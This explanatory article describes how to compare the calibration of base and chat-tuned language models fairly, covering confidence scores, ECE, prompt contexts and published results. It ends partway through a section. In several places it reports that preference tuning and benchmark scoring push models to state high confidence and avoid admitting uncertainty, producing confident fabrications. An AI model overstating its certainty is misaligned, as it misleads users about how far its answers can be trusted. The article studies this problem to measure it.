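# How to compare the calibration of base and chat-tuned language models

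## What is compared, and the two explanations for the gap

A language model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. If fewer are right, it is overconfident. Since 2022, researchers have reported that models fresh from pretraining are close to well calibrated, and that the chat assistants made from them are often much less so. One possible explanation is that models learn to imitate their pretraining text, much of which has an assertive tone. Another is that later training on human preferences causes the gap. Deciding between these explanations requires a fair comparison of the two kinds of model, but many comparisons also change the prompt and the measure of confidence.

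### The two kinds of model

In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network on a very large collection of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), to give a high probability to whichever token comes next. A *base model* is the product of this training alone. It continues text, and whether the continuation answers a question depends on the preceding text. RLHF Book's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then John McCain. The lecture adds that base models have become more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. A base model from 2026 may therefore handle a plain question better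 than one from 2020.

A *chat-tuned model* is a base model after *post-training*, which usually has several stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example conversations with the same next-token objective used to train the base model. In the next, preference fine-tuning, people or another model compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then adjusts the language model towards responses with a high reward, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The change that matters for calibration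 is in preference fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce responses that score well instead of predicting given text.

### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

Measuring calibration requires a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. The confidence can come from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of an answer (*token confidence*) or from a statement in the output, such as "I am 80% sure" (*verbalized confidence*). Token confidence is easy to get for a multiple-choice question that ends in "Answer:", because the evaluator can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token without having the model generate any text.

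A *reliability diagram* groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) includes a reliability diagram for practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Where GPT-4's average confidence was 0.96, 93% of its answers were right, which puts the point just below the diagonal. At a similar confidence, its predecessor GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, so its point is far below the diagonal.

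*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With N answers in M bins, where B_m is the set of answers in bin m,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. Take 100 answers in three bins:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
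|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.125, so confidence differs from accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on average. Most of that difference comes from the top bin. The bottom bin is slightly *under*confident, but ECE alone does not show the direction of the error because the formula takes absolute values.

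A low ECE also does not mean that a model is good at the task, or that its confidence is informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

### The GPT-4 plots

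The debate over chat-tuned models began in earnest in March 2023, when *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) printed two reliability diagrams side by side. One shows GPT-4 after pretraining, and the other, labeled "ppo", shows it after post-training. Both use the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Confidence is the probability the model gives to an answer letter, and each of the four options counts as a separate prediction. If the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the question contributes four data points, only one of them for a right answer.

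ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. OpenAI writes in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". Unlike many later comparisons, this one uses the same questions and type of score for both models. But the caption omits the number of questions and the prompts, and the second plot shows the model only after all of post-training, so the two plots cannot show which stage worsened calibration.

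Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had already found good calibration in Anthropic's base models a year earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using lettered multiple-choice questions. They also reported that a simple temperature adjustment corrected much of the miscalibration of RLHF models.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six pairs of base and chat-tuned models on MMLU and found that the chat-tuned model had the higher ECE in every pair. The gaps ranged from 0.057 (base) versus 0.109 (chat-tuned) for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.062 versus 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. *DiCal* (2026) shows the same pattern in reliability diagrams for Llama 3.1 8B and several post-trained versions of it.

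Evidence of this kind now comes mostly from models with downloadable weights. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and OLMo 3, and found that none of them covered calibration.

### The pretraining-text account

The pretraining-text account holds that models sound overconfident because they have learned to write like the text they were trained on. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what a writer would have written next, and people seldom publish a page to say that they do not know something. Reference works and news reports mostly state things without hedging, and writers who do hedge are often following the conventions of a genre. On this account, a model's expressions of doubt are also imitation and have little connection to whether its answer is right.

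An early version of the imitation explanation came from Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*. They inserted fifty expressions of certainty or doubt into trivia prompts and found that GPT-3's accuracy averaged 40% after phrases that strengthen a claim and 47% after phrases that weaken it. They offered imitation as a possible explanation because, on question-answering websites in a popular pretraining corpus, expressions of doubt tended to go with answers and expressions of certainty with questions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, repeats this explanation for stated confidence. However, the experiment varied the confidence in the prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about the confidence in a model's own answers.

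Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) give the strongest version of this account in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*. They trained a small model (318 million parameters) on Classical Chinese alone, with no post-training. Its probabilities separated fact from invention, with an average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) of 31 for real historical events and 75 for made-up ones. But the model used markers of uncertainty more often on familiar questions (8.3% of outputs) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), the reverse of honest hedging. The researchers attribute this to a formula of courtly modesty, "this foolish minister does not know", which often introduces a detailed and confident answer in the old texts. They conclude that saying "I don't know" when warranted does not emerge from language modelling and needs explicit training, for instance by RLHF.

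That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The hedging rates come from seven checkpoints of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call the difference suggestive. They also tested English and Japanese models, but none had more than 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The perplexity of a prompt about an event measures how familiar the event is to the model, which is different from the model's confidence in an answer.

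Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied imitation by asking chat-tuned models for the probability that their answer was correct, then estimating which training examples most influenced that number. In OLMo2-13B, examples that shared only wording about confidence had more influence than examples about the topic of the question (a ratio of 0.78, where 1 means equal influence). In the smaller OLMo2-7B, examples about the topic had clearly more influence (1.42). Imitation of confident phrasing therefore looks plausible for the 13B model and much less so for the 7B model. The ratio for OLMo2-13B was also about the same in post-training data (0.80) as in pretraining data (0.75), so a model may well imitate confident text without having learned to do so in pretraining.

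### The preference-tuning account

The preference-tuning account begins with a reason to expect good calibration from pretraining. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that actually follows. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a simple correction to a miscalibrated model's confidence would lower this loss, so a well-trained model should already have found it. For example, a model might be right only 60% of the time on questions where it has 70% confidence. If each question is a choice between "this answer" and "some other answer", the expected loss is 0.696 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.673 at 0.6. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for a weaker notion of calibration. If a base model puts too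 much or too little total probability on its likelier outputs, rescaling those probabilities reduces the loss.

According to Nakkiran and colleagues, the argument holds only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it begins to write. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for one that requires a long calculation. When the model can do this, the argument also covers supervised fine-tuning, because the loss is the same.

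Training for reward can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 80% of them and answer B for 20%. Let q be the probability the model gives to A. Cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.8. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest at q = 1. In practice, RLHF includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model, and DPO aims at the same penalized objective. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(0.6/β). With β = 0.3, odds of 4 to 1 become about 30 to 1, so token confidence in A rises from 80% to 97%, while A is still right 80% of the time.

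Several papers describe this concentration of probability. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to "preference collapse", in which training on preferences drives out alternatives to the favoured response. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the same division as the argument above, with pretraining and supervised fine-tuning promoting calibration, and DPO, PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, degrading it.

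Preference fine-tuning can also change how a model words its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a public reward model to score answers phrased in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human judgments behind such reward models, hedges were a little more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the annotators seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues found that reward models used for PPO favour high stated confidence regardless of response quality.

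Kalai and colleagues describe another incentive, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore have reason to train them not to express uncertainty.

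### What each account predicts, and for which quantity

In their strongest forms the two accounts make these predictions:

| Model | Pretraining-text account | Preference-tuning account |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The wording is already too certain, and hedges follow genre instead of accuracy | Token confidence matches accuracy, and hedges are about as common as in ordinary text |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Little change, except where the example conversations hedge more or less than the pretraining text | Still close to calibrated, because the loss is the same |
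| After preference fine-tuning | Still too certain, with little further increase | A clear jump: probability concentrates on one answer, hedges become rarer and stated confidence rises |

The pretraining-text account is mainly about how certain the wording sounds. The preference-tuning account covers wording too, but its mathematical core concerns how concentrated the token probabilities are. A model's wording can sound certain even when its token probabilities are widely spread. For example, if a base model's training data didn't include a certain person's birthday, the model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Its token confidence in any one date would be about 0.3%, which is excellent calibration. Yet a sample from it would read "She was born on 4 March", a confident fabrication that shows none of that uncertainty.

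So both accounts could be true of the same model, and evidence for one is often no evidence against the other. Flat, assertive sentences from a base model are compatible with the preference-tuning account as long as the underlying probabilities are well calibrated. A jump in token ECE after RLHF, such as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-4, doesn't show whether the model's wording was already too certain beforehand. Testing the accounts against each other requires measuring the same quantity at each stage of training. For stated confidence, the preference-tuning account fails if the base model's confidence is already as inflated as the final model's, and the pretraining-text account fails if the inflation appears only after the preference stage.

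### When everything changes at once

Suppose a team tests a base model on MMLU with five solved examples before each question, and takes its confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The team then opens the chat-tuned version in a chat window, types in the same questions and asks for an answer with a percentage. The chat-tuned model turns out far more overconfident. Post-training is one possible reason, but a good deal else differs between the two tests:

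- The confidence is a token probability in one case and a number written by the model in the other.
- The base model has five examples that show it the format, and the chat-tuned model has none. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved when they went from no examples to five.
- The chat window wraps the question in a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and may add instructions that the team never sees.
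- The base model only has to rank four letters. The chat-tuned model writes out a reply, perhaps with several paragraphs of reasoning before the answer.
- Letter probabilities are exact, whereas the chat window returns one random sample, at a setting the team may not know.
- All four options can count towards the base model's ECE, but only the chosen answer has a percentage in the chat.
- Every question yields letter probabilities. Some chat replies will contain no percentage, or no clear answer, and the team has to decide what to do with them.
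- The two set-ups will rarely give the same accuracy, and a difference in accuracy can move ECE by itself.

The first of these differences can outweigh the training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured both kinds of confidence on both kinds of model, without going through a chat window. For Llama 3.1 8B their ECE values were:

| | Base model | Chat-tuned model, with chat template |
|---|---|---|
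| Token confidence | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Stated percentage | 0.348 | 0.513 |

The mismatched comparison is between 0.066 and 0.513, a gap of 0.447. With the same score on both sides, the gap is 0.100 for token confidence and 0.165 for stated percentages. The change of score accounts for 63% of the mismatched gap if one switches the score first, and 78% if one switches the model first.

The stated percentages look so poorly calibrated partly because the evaluators asked for one on every option, including the three wrong ones. A model that states 80% for all four options has an ECE of 0.55, because only 25% of them are correct. Even the matched gaps don't isolate the effect of training, since only the chat-tuned model was given the question in a chat template.

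## Choosing the confidence score

Comparing calibration requires a confidence score for each answer, and there are four common ways to get one: token confidence, P(True), verbalized confidence and sampling agreement. They measure different things, and some are easier to get from a base model than others. The choice also affects which model looks better calibrated. For one pair of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the chat-tuned version looks far worse calibrated than the base model, somewhat worse or clearly better, depending on which scores the evaluator compares.

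### How to compute each score

*Token confidence* is the probability the model gives to the answer itself. For an answer a with n tokens after a text x, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P(a\mid x)=P(a_1\mid x)\cdot P(a_2\mid x,a_1)\cdots P(a_n\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so many evaluators use the geometric mean instead, which is the n-th root of the product for an answer with n tokens. For an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.36, the geometric mean is 0.71, and the first token's probability alone is 0.9. With lettered options, the answer is a single token, so all three scores are the same.

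A base model can give token confidence for any text, so it doesn't have to follow instructions. But the prompt does need to include the answer options. Kadavath and colleagues call this crucial, because without the options the probability of a right answer is split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In free text, token confidence also partly measures how natural the wording is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word fits the words before it.

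Kadavath and colleagues introduced *P(True)*. The evaluator shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability of "A" as the next token. Like token confidence, P(True) requires access to the model's probabilities, but it measures confidence in the answer's truth rather than its wording. Solved examples in the prompt matter a great deal for base models. Without them, Kadavath and colleagues' models gave their own answers a P(True) that was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, although the examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

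*Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model states in its output. The evaluator can ask for an answer and a probability together, ask for the probability in a second turn, or offer phrases such as "almost certain" and convert the model's choice to a number. *Hedging* in ordinary answers is a related signal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second language model to score words such as "probably" and "might" in each answer.

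A base model may respond to a request for a percentage by continuing with another question, or with text that contains no number. Solved examples with percentages can help, though the numbers in them may then influence the numbers in the output. The alternative is to generate nothing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compute the probability of every completion from "0%" to "100%" and take the likeliest, after correcting for how likely each one is without the question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a variant that averages over the digit after "0.", with P(d) as the probability of digit d among the ten digits:

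$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

Suppose the digits 9, 8 and 5 stand for confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.55, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.88, whereas the most likely digit alone gives 0.95. Both methods produce a score for every question, even when the model would never have written a number, so the comparison covers every question. But the base model's "stated" confidence may then be a number that never appears in its output.

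The averaging is also useful for chat-tuned models, because the numbers they write take very few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values across SST-2, a sentiment benchmark, and stated exactly 95% more than half the time. Averaging over the digits of the percentage produced 630 different values on the same data.

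*Sampling agreement* is the share of M sampled answers that match the chosen answer ỹ:

$$C=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i=\tilde{y}]$$

Agreement among sampled answers can be measured from text alone, so it works for closed models. The evaluator needs a rule for when two answers are the same, and a base model needs examples in its prompt that keep its answers short and in one format. Kadavath and colleagues used ten examples on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. When the answer is a single letter, agreement estimates token confidence, with an error that depends on the number of samples and the sampling temperature. When the answer is free text, agreement and token confidence can differ widely. If a model gives "George Washington" a probability of 0.5 and "Washington" 0.4, token confidence in the likelier wording is 0.5, but agreement will be around 0.9 if the rule counts both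 as the same answer.

### No score is always better calibrated

The idea of asking a chat-tuned model for its confidence goes back to Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five models, all tuned with human feedback, on three sets of factual questions, and reported that verbalized confidence often halved ECE relative to the models' "conditional probabilities". They estimated these probabilities from ten samples because many of the models gave no access to token probabilities, so their baseline was what this report calls sampling agreement.

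The size of the improvement also depended on the prompt. These are their ECE values on SciQ, a set of science exam questions:

| Model | Agreement of 10 samples | One guess with a probability | Four guesses, each with a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

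With a single guess, stated confidence was a little better for the two GPT models and worse for both Claude models. The large gains on this dataset came from asking for four guesses and using the most probable one. On TriviaQA, stated confidence with a single guess was enough to halve GPT-3.5's error, from 0.140 to 0.068. Tian and colleagues did not ask any base model to state its confidence, so we can't tell from their results whether post-training improved or worsened stated confidence.

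In the same year, Xiong and colleagues reported less favourable results for stated confidence. Across eight datasets, most of them reasoning tasks, the average ECE was 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. On grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), most stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues also measured AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 when confidence carries no information. GPT-4 averaged only 0.627. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence on every problem, including those it got wrong. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

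Agreement between five samples was much better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues found that it raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927. Averaged over five datasets, AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.730 and ECE fell from 0.250 to 0.187. These results can be reconciled with Tian and colleagues' finding, despite the apparent conflict. When Xiong and colleagues asked for several guesses in one response, as Tian and colleagues had done, ECE was 0.178, slightly better than with agreement, but AUROC was 0.652, clearly worse. Asking for several guesses lowered the overall level of confidence, while repeated sampling was better at identifying errors.

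Later results show no general winner. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (lower is better). On TriviaQA, P(True) scored better than stated confidence for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct (0.170 against 0.272) but worse for Qwen3-8B (0.325 against 0.246) and gpt-oss-20b (0.244 against 0.120). On GSM8K, stated confidence was better for all three. Adding three solved examples made stated confidence slightly worse for every model on TriviaQA and slightly better for every model on GSM8K. Using examples to get a confidence number from a base model is therefore likely to change the number's calibration as well as its format.

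The language of the questions can matter too. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token confidence were about equally well calibrated on English questions, but in African languages stated confidence had a higher ECE (0.561) than token confidence (0.429). Merdjanovska and colleagues found the opposite order for Qwen3-32B, with an average ECE over four classification tasks of 0.235 for stated confidence and 0.283 for token confidence. Sampling agreement was the best detector of errors in Xiong and colleagues' tests, but in Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests it had the lowest AUROC of Qwen3-32B's confidence scores (0.573, from only four samples).

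For closed models, stated confidence is often the most practical score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) used it to compare 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated. The comparison included no base models, so it provides little evidence about the effect of post-training.

Even the direction of the base–chat gap is less settled than the MMLU results suggest. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight base–chat pairs on sorting user requests by purpose, using an approximate confidence measure for free text. Tuning made ECE worse in five pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066. The task, models and score all differ from those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, so we can't attribute the reversal to the score alone. But it is a reason not to assume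 that chat-tuned models are worse calibrated on every measure.

### The same answer in three contexts

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Asking a model for its confidence can change its answer. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, prompts with and without a confidence request led to the same option on only 73% of the African-language questions. Kim and Kang (2026) removed this problem in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* by holding the answers fixed.

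They took five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, which makes 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Every model answered under Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a guess and a probability. This gave one answer, one stated confidence and one label (right or wrong) per question, and none of the three changed afterwards. Kim and Kang then computed the token confidence of that same answer after three different texts, or *scoring contexts*:

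| Scoring context | Average token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare: the user's turn has the question and "Answer:", and the answer opens the assistant's turn | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" slot: the user's turn has only the question, and the assistant's turn opens with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| "Guess:" slot: the full prompt that produced the answer, with "Guess:" before it | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

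Stated confidence, which was the same throughout, had an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702.

The average ECE of token confidence is nearly the same in both contexts, but only because changes in individual settings cancel out. Within a setting, going from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot changed the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average, compared with an average gap of 0.304 in the bare context. For AUROC, the average change was 0.189 and the average gap in the bare context was 0.145. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better-calibrated score in one context was the worse-calibrated score in the other, and the 95% intervals for the gap excluded zero in both contexts. The score with the higher AUROC also changed in 8 settings by the same test, or in 13 if the intervals are ignored.

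The ECE comparison reverses because the level of the token scores changes with the context. Take a model that is right 60% of the time and states 87% confidence on average. Suppose its token confidence averages 15% in the bare context and 73% in the "Guess:" slot. If each score is consistently too high or consistently too low, its ECE is the distance between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.27 for the stated number, 0.45 for the bare token score and 0.13 for the token score in the "Guess:" slot. Stated confidence therefore has a lower ECE than the bare token score but a higher one than the "Guess:" token score, even though the model, the answer and the label are the same. For a model that is right 30% of the time, the bare token score would be closer to accuracy.

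Token confidence in the "Guess:" slot separated right from wrong answers better than the bare scores did in all 20 settings, as measured by AUROC. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, the context must have changed how they ranked by confidence, and rescaling the bare scores could not have produced the same order. A correction fitted in one context also can't be used in another. When Kim and Kang tried this, the Brier score was worse in every setting than with a correction fitted in the context where it was used.

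### Which part of the prompt matters

The bare context and the "Guess:" slot differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the parts of the longer prompt one at a time. Moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's made little difference. The large gain came from an instruction to give only a short guess, which didn't mention confidence. With "Answer:" in place, this instruction raised the AUROC of token confidence from 0.549 to 0.722. When they built up the prompt with "Guess:" instead, the final addition, a request for a probability, changed AUROC by only −0.002 but raised average token confidence.

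A plausible reason is that a chat-tuned model given a bare question is likely to begin a full sentence. A two-word answer then has a low probability whether it is right or wrong, so the score mostly measures how unusual it is for the model to answer so briefly. When the prompt asks for a short guess, the score depends more on the answer itself.

Answers also have an advantage in the context that produced them. Kim and Kang had each model answer the same questions under the short-guess instruction, then scored both sets of answers. In the bare context, which produced neither set, the average token confidence was almost the same for both. In the "Guess:" slot, it was 0.187 higher for the answers generated there. When Kim and Kang repeated the main comparison with the other set, AUROC was highest under the prompt that had produced those answers (0.775, against 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot).

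The effect is much smaller when the answer is a letter. On multiple-choice versions of SciQ and MMLU, the change of context moved the ECE gap by 0.057 or less for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, with 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ. The bare prompt in this format already told the model to reply with a letter only, which is probably why so little changed. In free text, four larger models with 14 to 72 billion parameters showed shifts at least as large as the smaller ones.

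Kim and Kang also tested the base versions of their five models, which is the most important check for a comparison with base models. The average shift in ECE was 0.140, about half that of the chat-tuned versions, and AUROC improved in the "Guess:" slot in only 9 of 20 settings. Many base outputs were dropped because they ignored the requested format, so the base and chat-tuned results cover different sets of questions. Still, if a longer prompt changes a chat-tuned model's token confidence more than its base model's, the gap between the models will depend on the context even when the evaluator uses token confidence for both.

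### Score and label must concern the same answer

In all their comparisons, Kim and Kang require the stated confidence, the token confidence and the label to refer to the same answer from the same model. An evaluator can break this rule by computing the probability of the benchmark's reference answer and then checking whether the model's own answer was right.

Kim and Kang measured the effect of using the reference answer instead of the model's own answer in the "Guess:" slot. Average token confidence fell from 0.732 to 0.273, and the ECE gap changed by 0.224. AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783, which made token confidence look better at finding errors. This improvement is misleading because the correct answer has leaked into the confidence score. When a model answers correctly, its answer often matches the reference or comes close to it, so the reference gets a high probability. When the model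 answers wrongly, the reference is usually a different string with a low probability.

A model can rate an answer it didn't write, as long as the correctness label is for that same answer. Evaluators already do this when they ask for a model's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question. To test what affects stated confidence in this setting, Kim and Kang placed an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative form, although both were correct. Models also use the main form much more often in their own answers.

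Whether an answer was correct affected confidence less than wording did. The models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and in 46% of pairs they gave both exactly the same number. Confidence fell to 0.183 for answers taken from unrelated questions, so the models were not simply repeating a high value. On questions they had got wrong, they gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, although they weren't told whose answer it was. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a further effect with chat templates, where an answer gets more confidence in the assistant's turn than in the user's.

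Anyone comparing two models has to choose which answers the models will rate. If each model rates its own answers, the scores describe ordinary use, but the two sets of answers differ in difficulty and wording. If both models rate the same supplied answers, those differences disappear, but the wording may be closer to what one of the models would have written. Supplied options also include many wrong answers that neither model would have chosen.

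### One pair of models, nine gaps

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 27B on MMLU show how much is at stake. The base model answered without a chat template and the chat-tuned model with one, and ECE covers all four options of each question:

| Score | Base model | Chat-tuned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.1028 | 0.2453 | 0.143 |
| P(True) | 0.0428 | 0.3179 | 0.275 |
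| Stated percentage | 0.5213 | 0.6771 | 0.156 |

With matched scores, the chat-tuned model is worse calibrated every time. Suppose instead that one team has published P(True) for the base model and another has published stated percentages for the chat-tuned model. A reader who subtracts one from the other gets 0.6771 − 0.0428 = 0.634, more than twice the largest matched gap. With the scores the other way round, the result is 0.3179 − 0.5213 = −0.203, and post-training seems to have improved calibration. All nine combinations are:

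| | Base: token confidence | Base: P(True) | Base: stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-tuned: token confidence | **0.143** | 0.203 | −0.276 |
| Chat-tuned: P(True) | 0.215 | **0.275** | −0.203 |
| Chat-tuned: stated percentage | 0.574 | 0.634 | **0.156** |

Only the diagonal compares the two models on the same confidence score. Even there, the base model's stated percentages already have an ECE of 0.52, and stating 100% for every option would give 0.75, so overconfidence has much less room to grow than it does with P(True). The almost twofold larger increase in ECE for P(True) therefore doesn't show that post-training harms it almost twice as much.

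The base model's P(True) has the lowest ECE in the table, but it provides very little information about which option is right. Its Brier score is 0.1798, barely better than the 0.1875 from giving every option 25%, which would be perfectly calibrated here but useless. The base model's token confidence has more than twice the ECE but a much better Brier score of 0.1418. Part of the matched gap of 0.275 therefore arises because the chat-tuned model moved away from cautious, uninformative values.

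The choice of score can affect conclusions about what causes miscalibration. Averaged over all six pairs in the study, the ECE of P(True) rises from 0.096 in base models to 0.288 in chat-tuned ones. About two thirds of the final error therefore appears after pretraining, which, taken alone, seems to support the preference-tuning account. The ECE of stated percentages rises from 0.393 to 0.608, so about two thirds of the final error is already present in the base models. That result seems to support the pretraining-text account, but the base models' percentages are weak evidence for it. They are the most likely numbers from a list, obtained without solved examples, and may reflect which percentages are common in text more than any assessment of the answer.

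### A rule for choosing and reporting scores

The evaluator should use the same confidence score for both models and choose one that matches the claim being tested. To test whether post-training distorts a model's probabilities, the best choice is token confidence, preferably with lettered options, since a base model needs the least help to produce it. If the claim is about what users read, the evaluator has to use verbalized confidence and describe how they obtained it from the base model. P(True) works well for free-text answers with many possible wordings, provided that both models are given solved examples. Sampling agreement is the fallback when probabilities are unavailable, and a useful addition when finding errors matters more than the level of confidence.

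One score rarely supports a general claim that a model is "overconfident". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask evaluators to say which signal they tested. A base–chat comparison can go further by reporting one score from the probabilities and one from the output, each as a matched pair. If the two base–chat gaps conflict, the conclusion should report the conflict as a result.

Kim and Kang found no neutral context for token confidence, so the context should follow the use. For a model's confidence in its own answer, that means the prompt that produced the answer. Their checklist, adapted to two models, asks for the following:

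- the prompt and sampling settings that produced each answer, and the full text before the answer when the evaluator computed its score, including any chat template
- whose answer each score concerns, with the exact wording and source of any supplied answer
- how the evaluator combined token probabilities or, for a stated number, whether the model wrote it or the evaluator derived it from a list of candidates
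- the rule for marking answers right, and whether ECE covers only the chosen answer or every option
- AUROC next to ECE, the number of bins, and an interval for the gap computed on the same questions

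## Putting the same question to both models: examples, instructions and chat templates

Base and chat-tuned models respond differently to the same words, so they may be doing different tasks even when their confidence is measured the same way. Given a quiz question, a chat-tuned model answers it, but a base model may continue with another question. Evaluators therefore tend to give the base model solved examples and the chat-tuned model an instruction inside a chat template. The examples, the instruction and the template can each change a model's confidence, so if the prompts differ, training may not explain the whole difference in calibration.

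### What examples and instructions add

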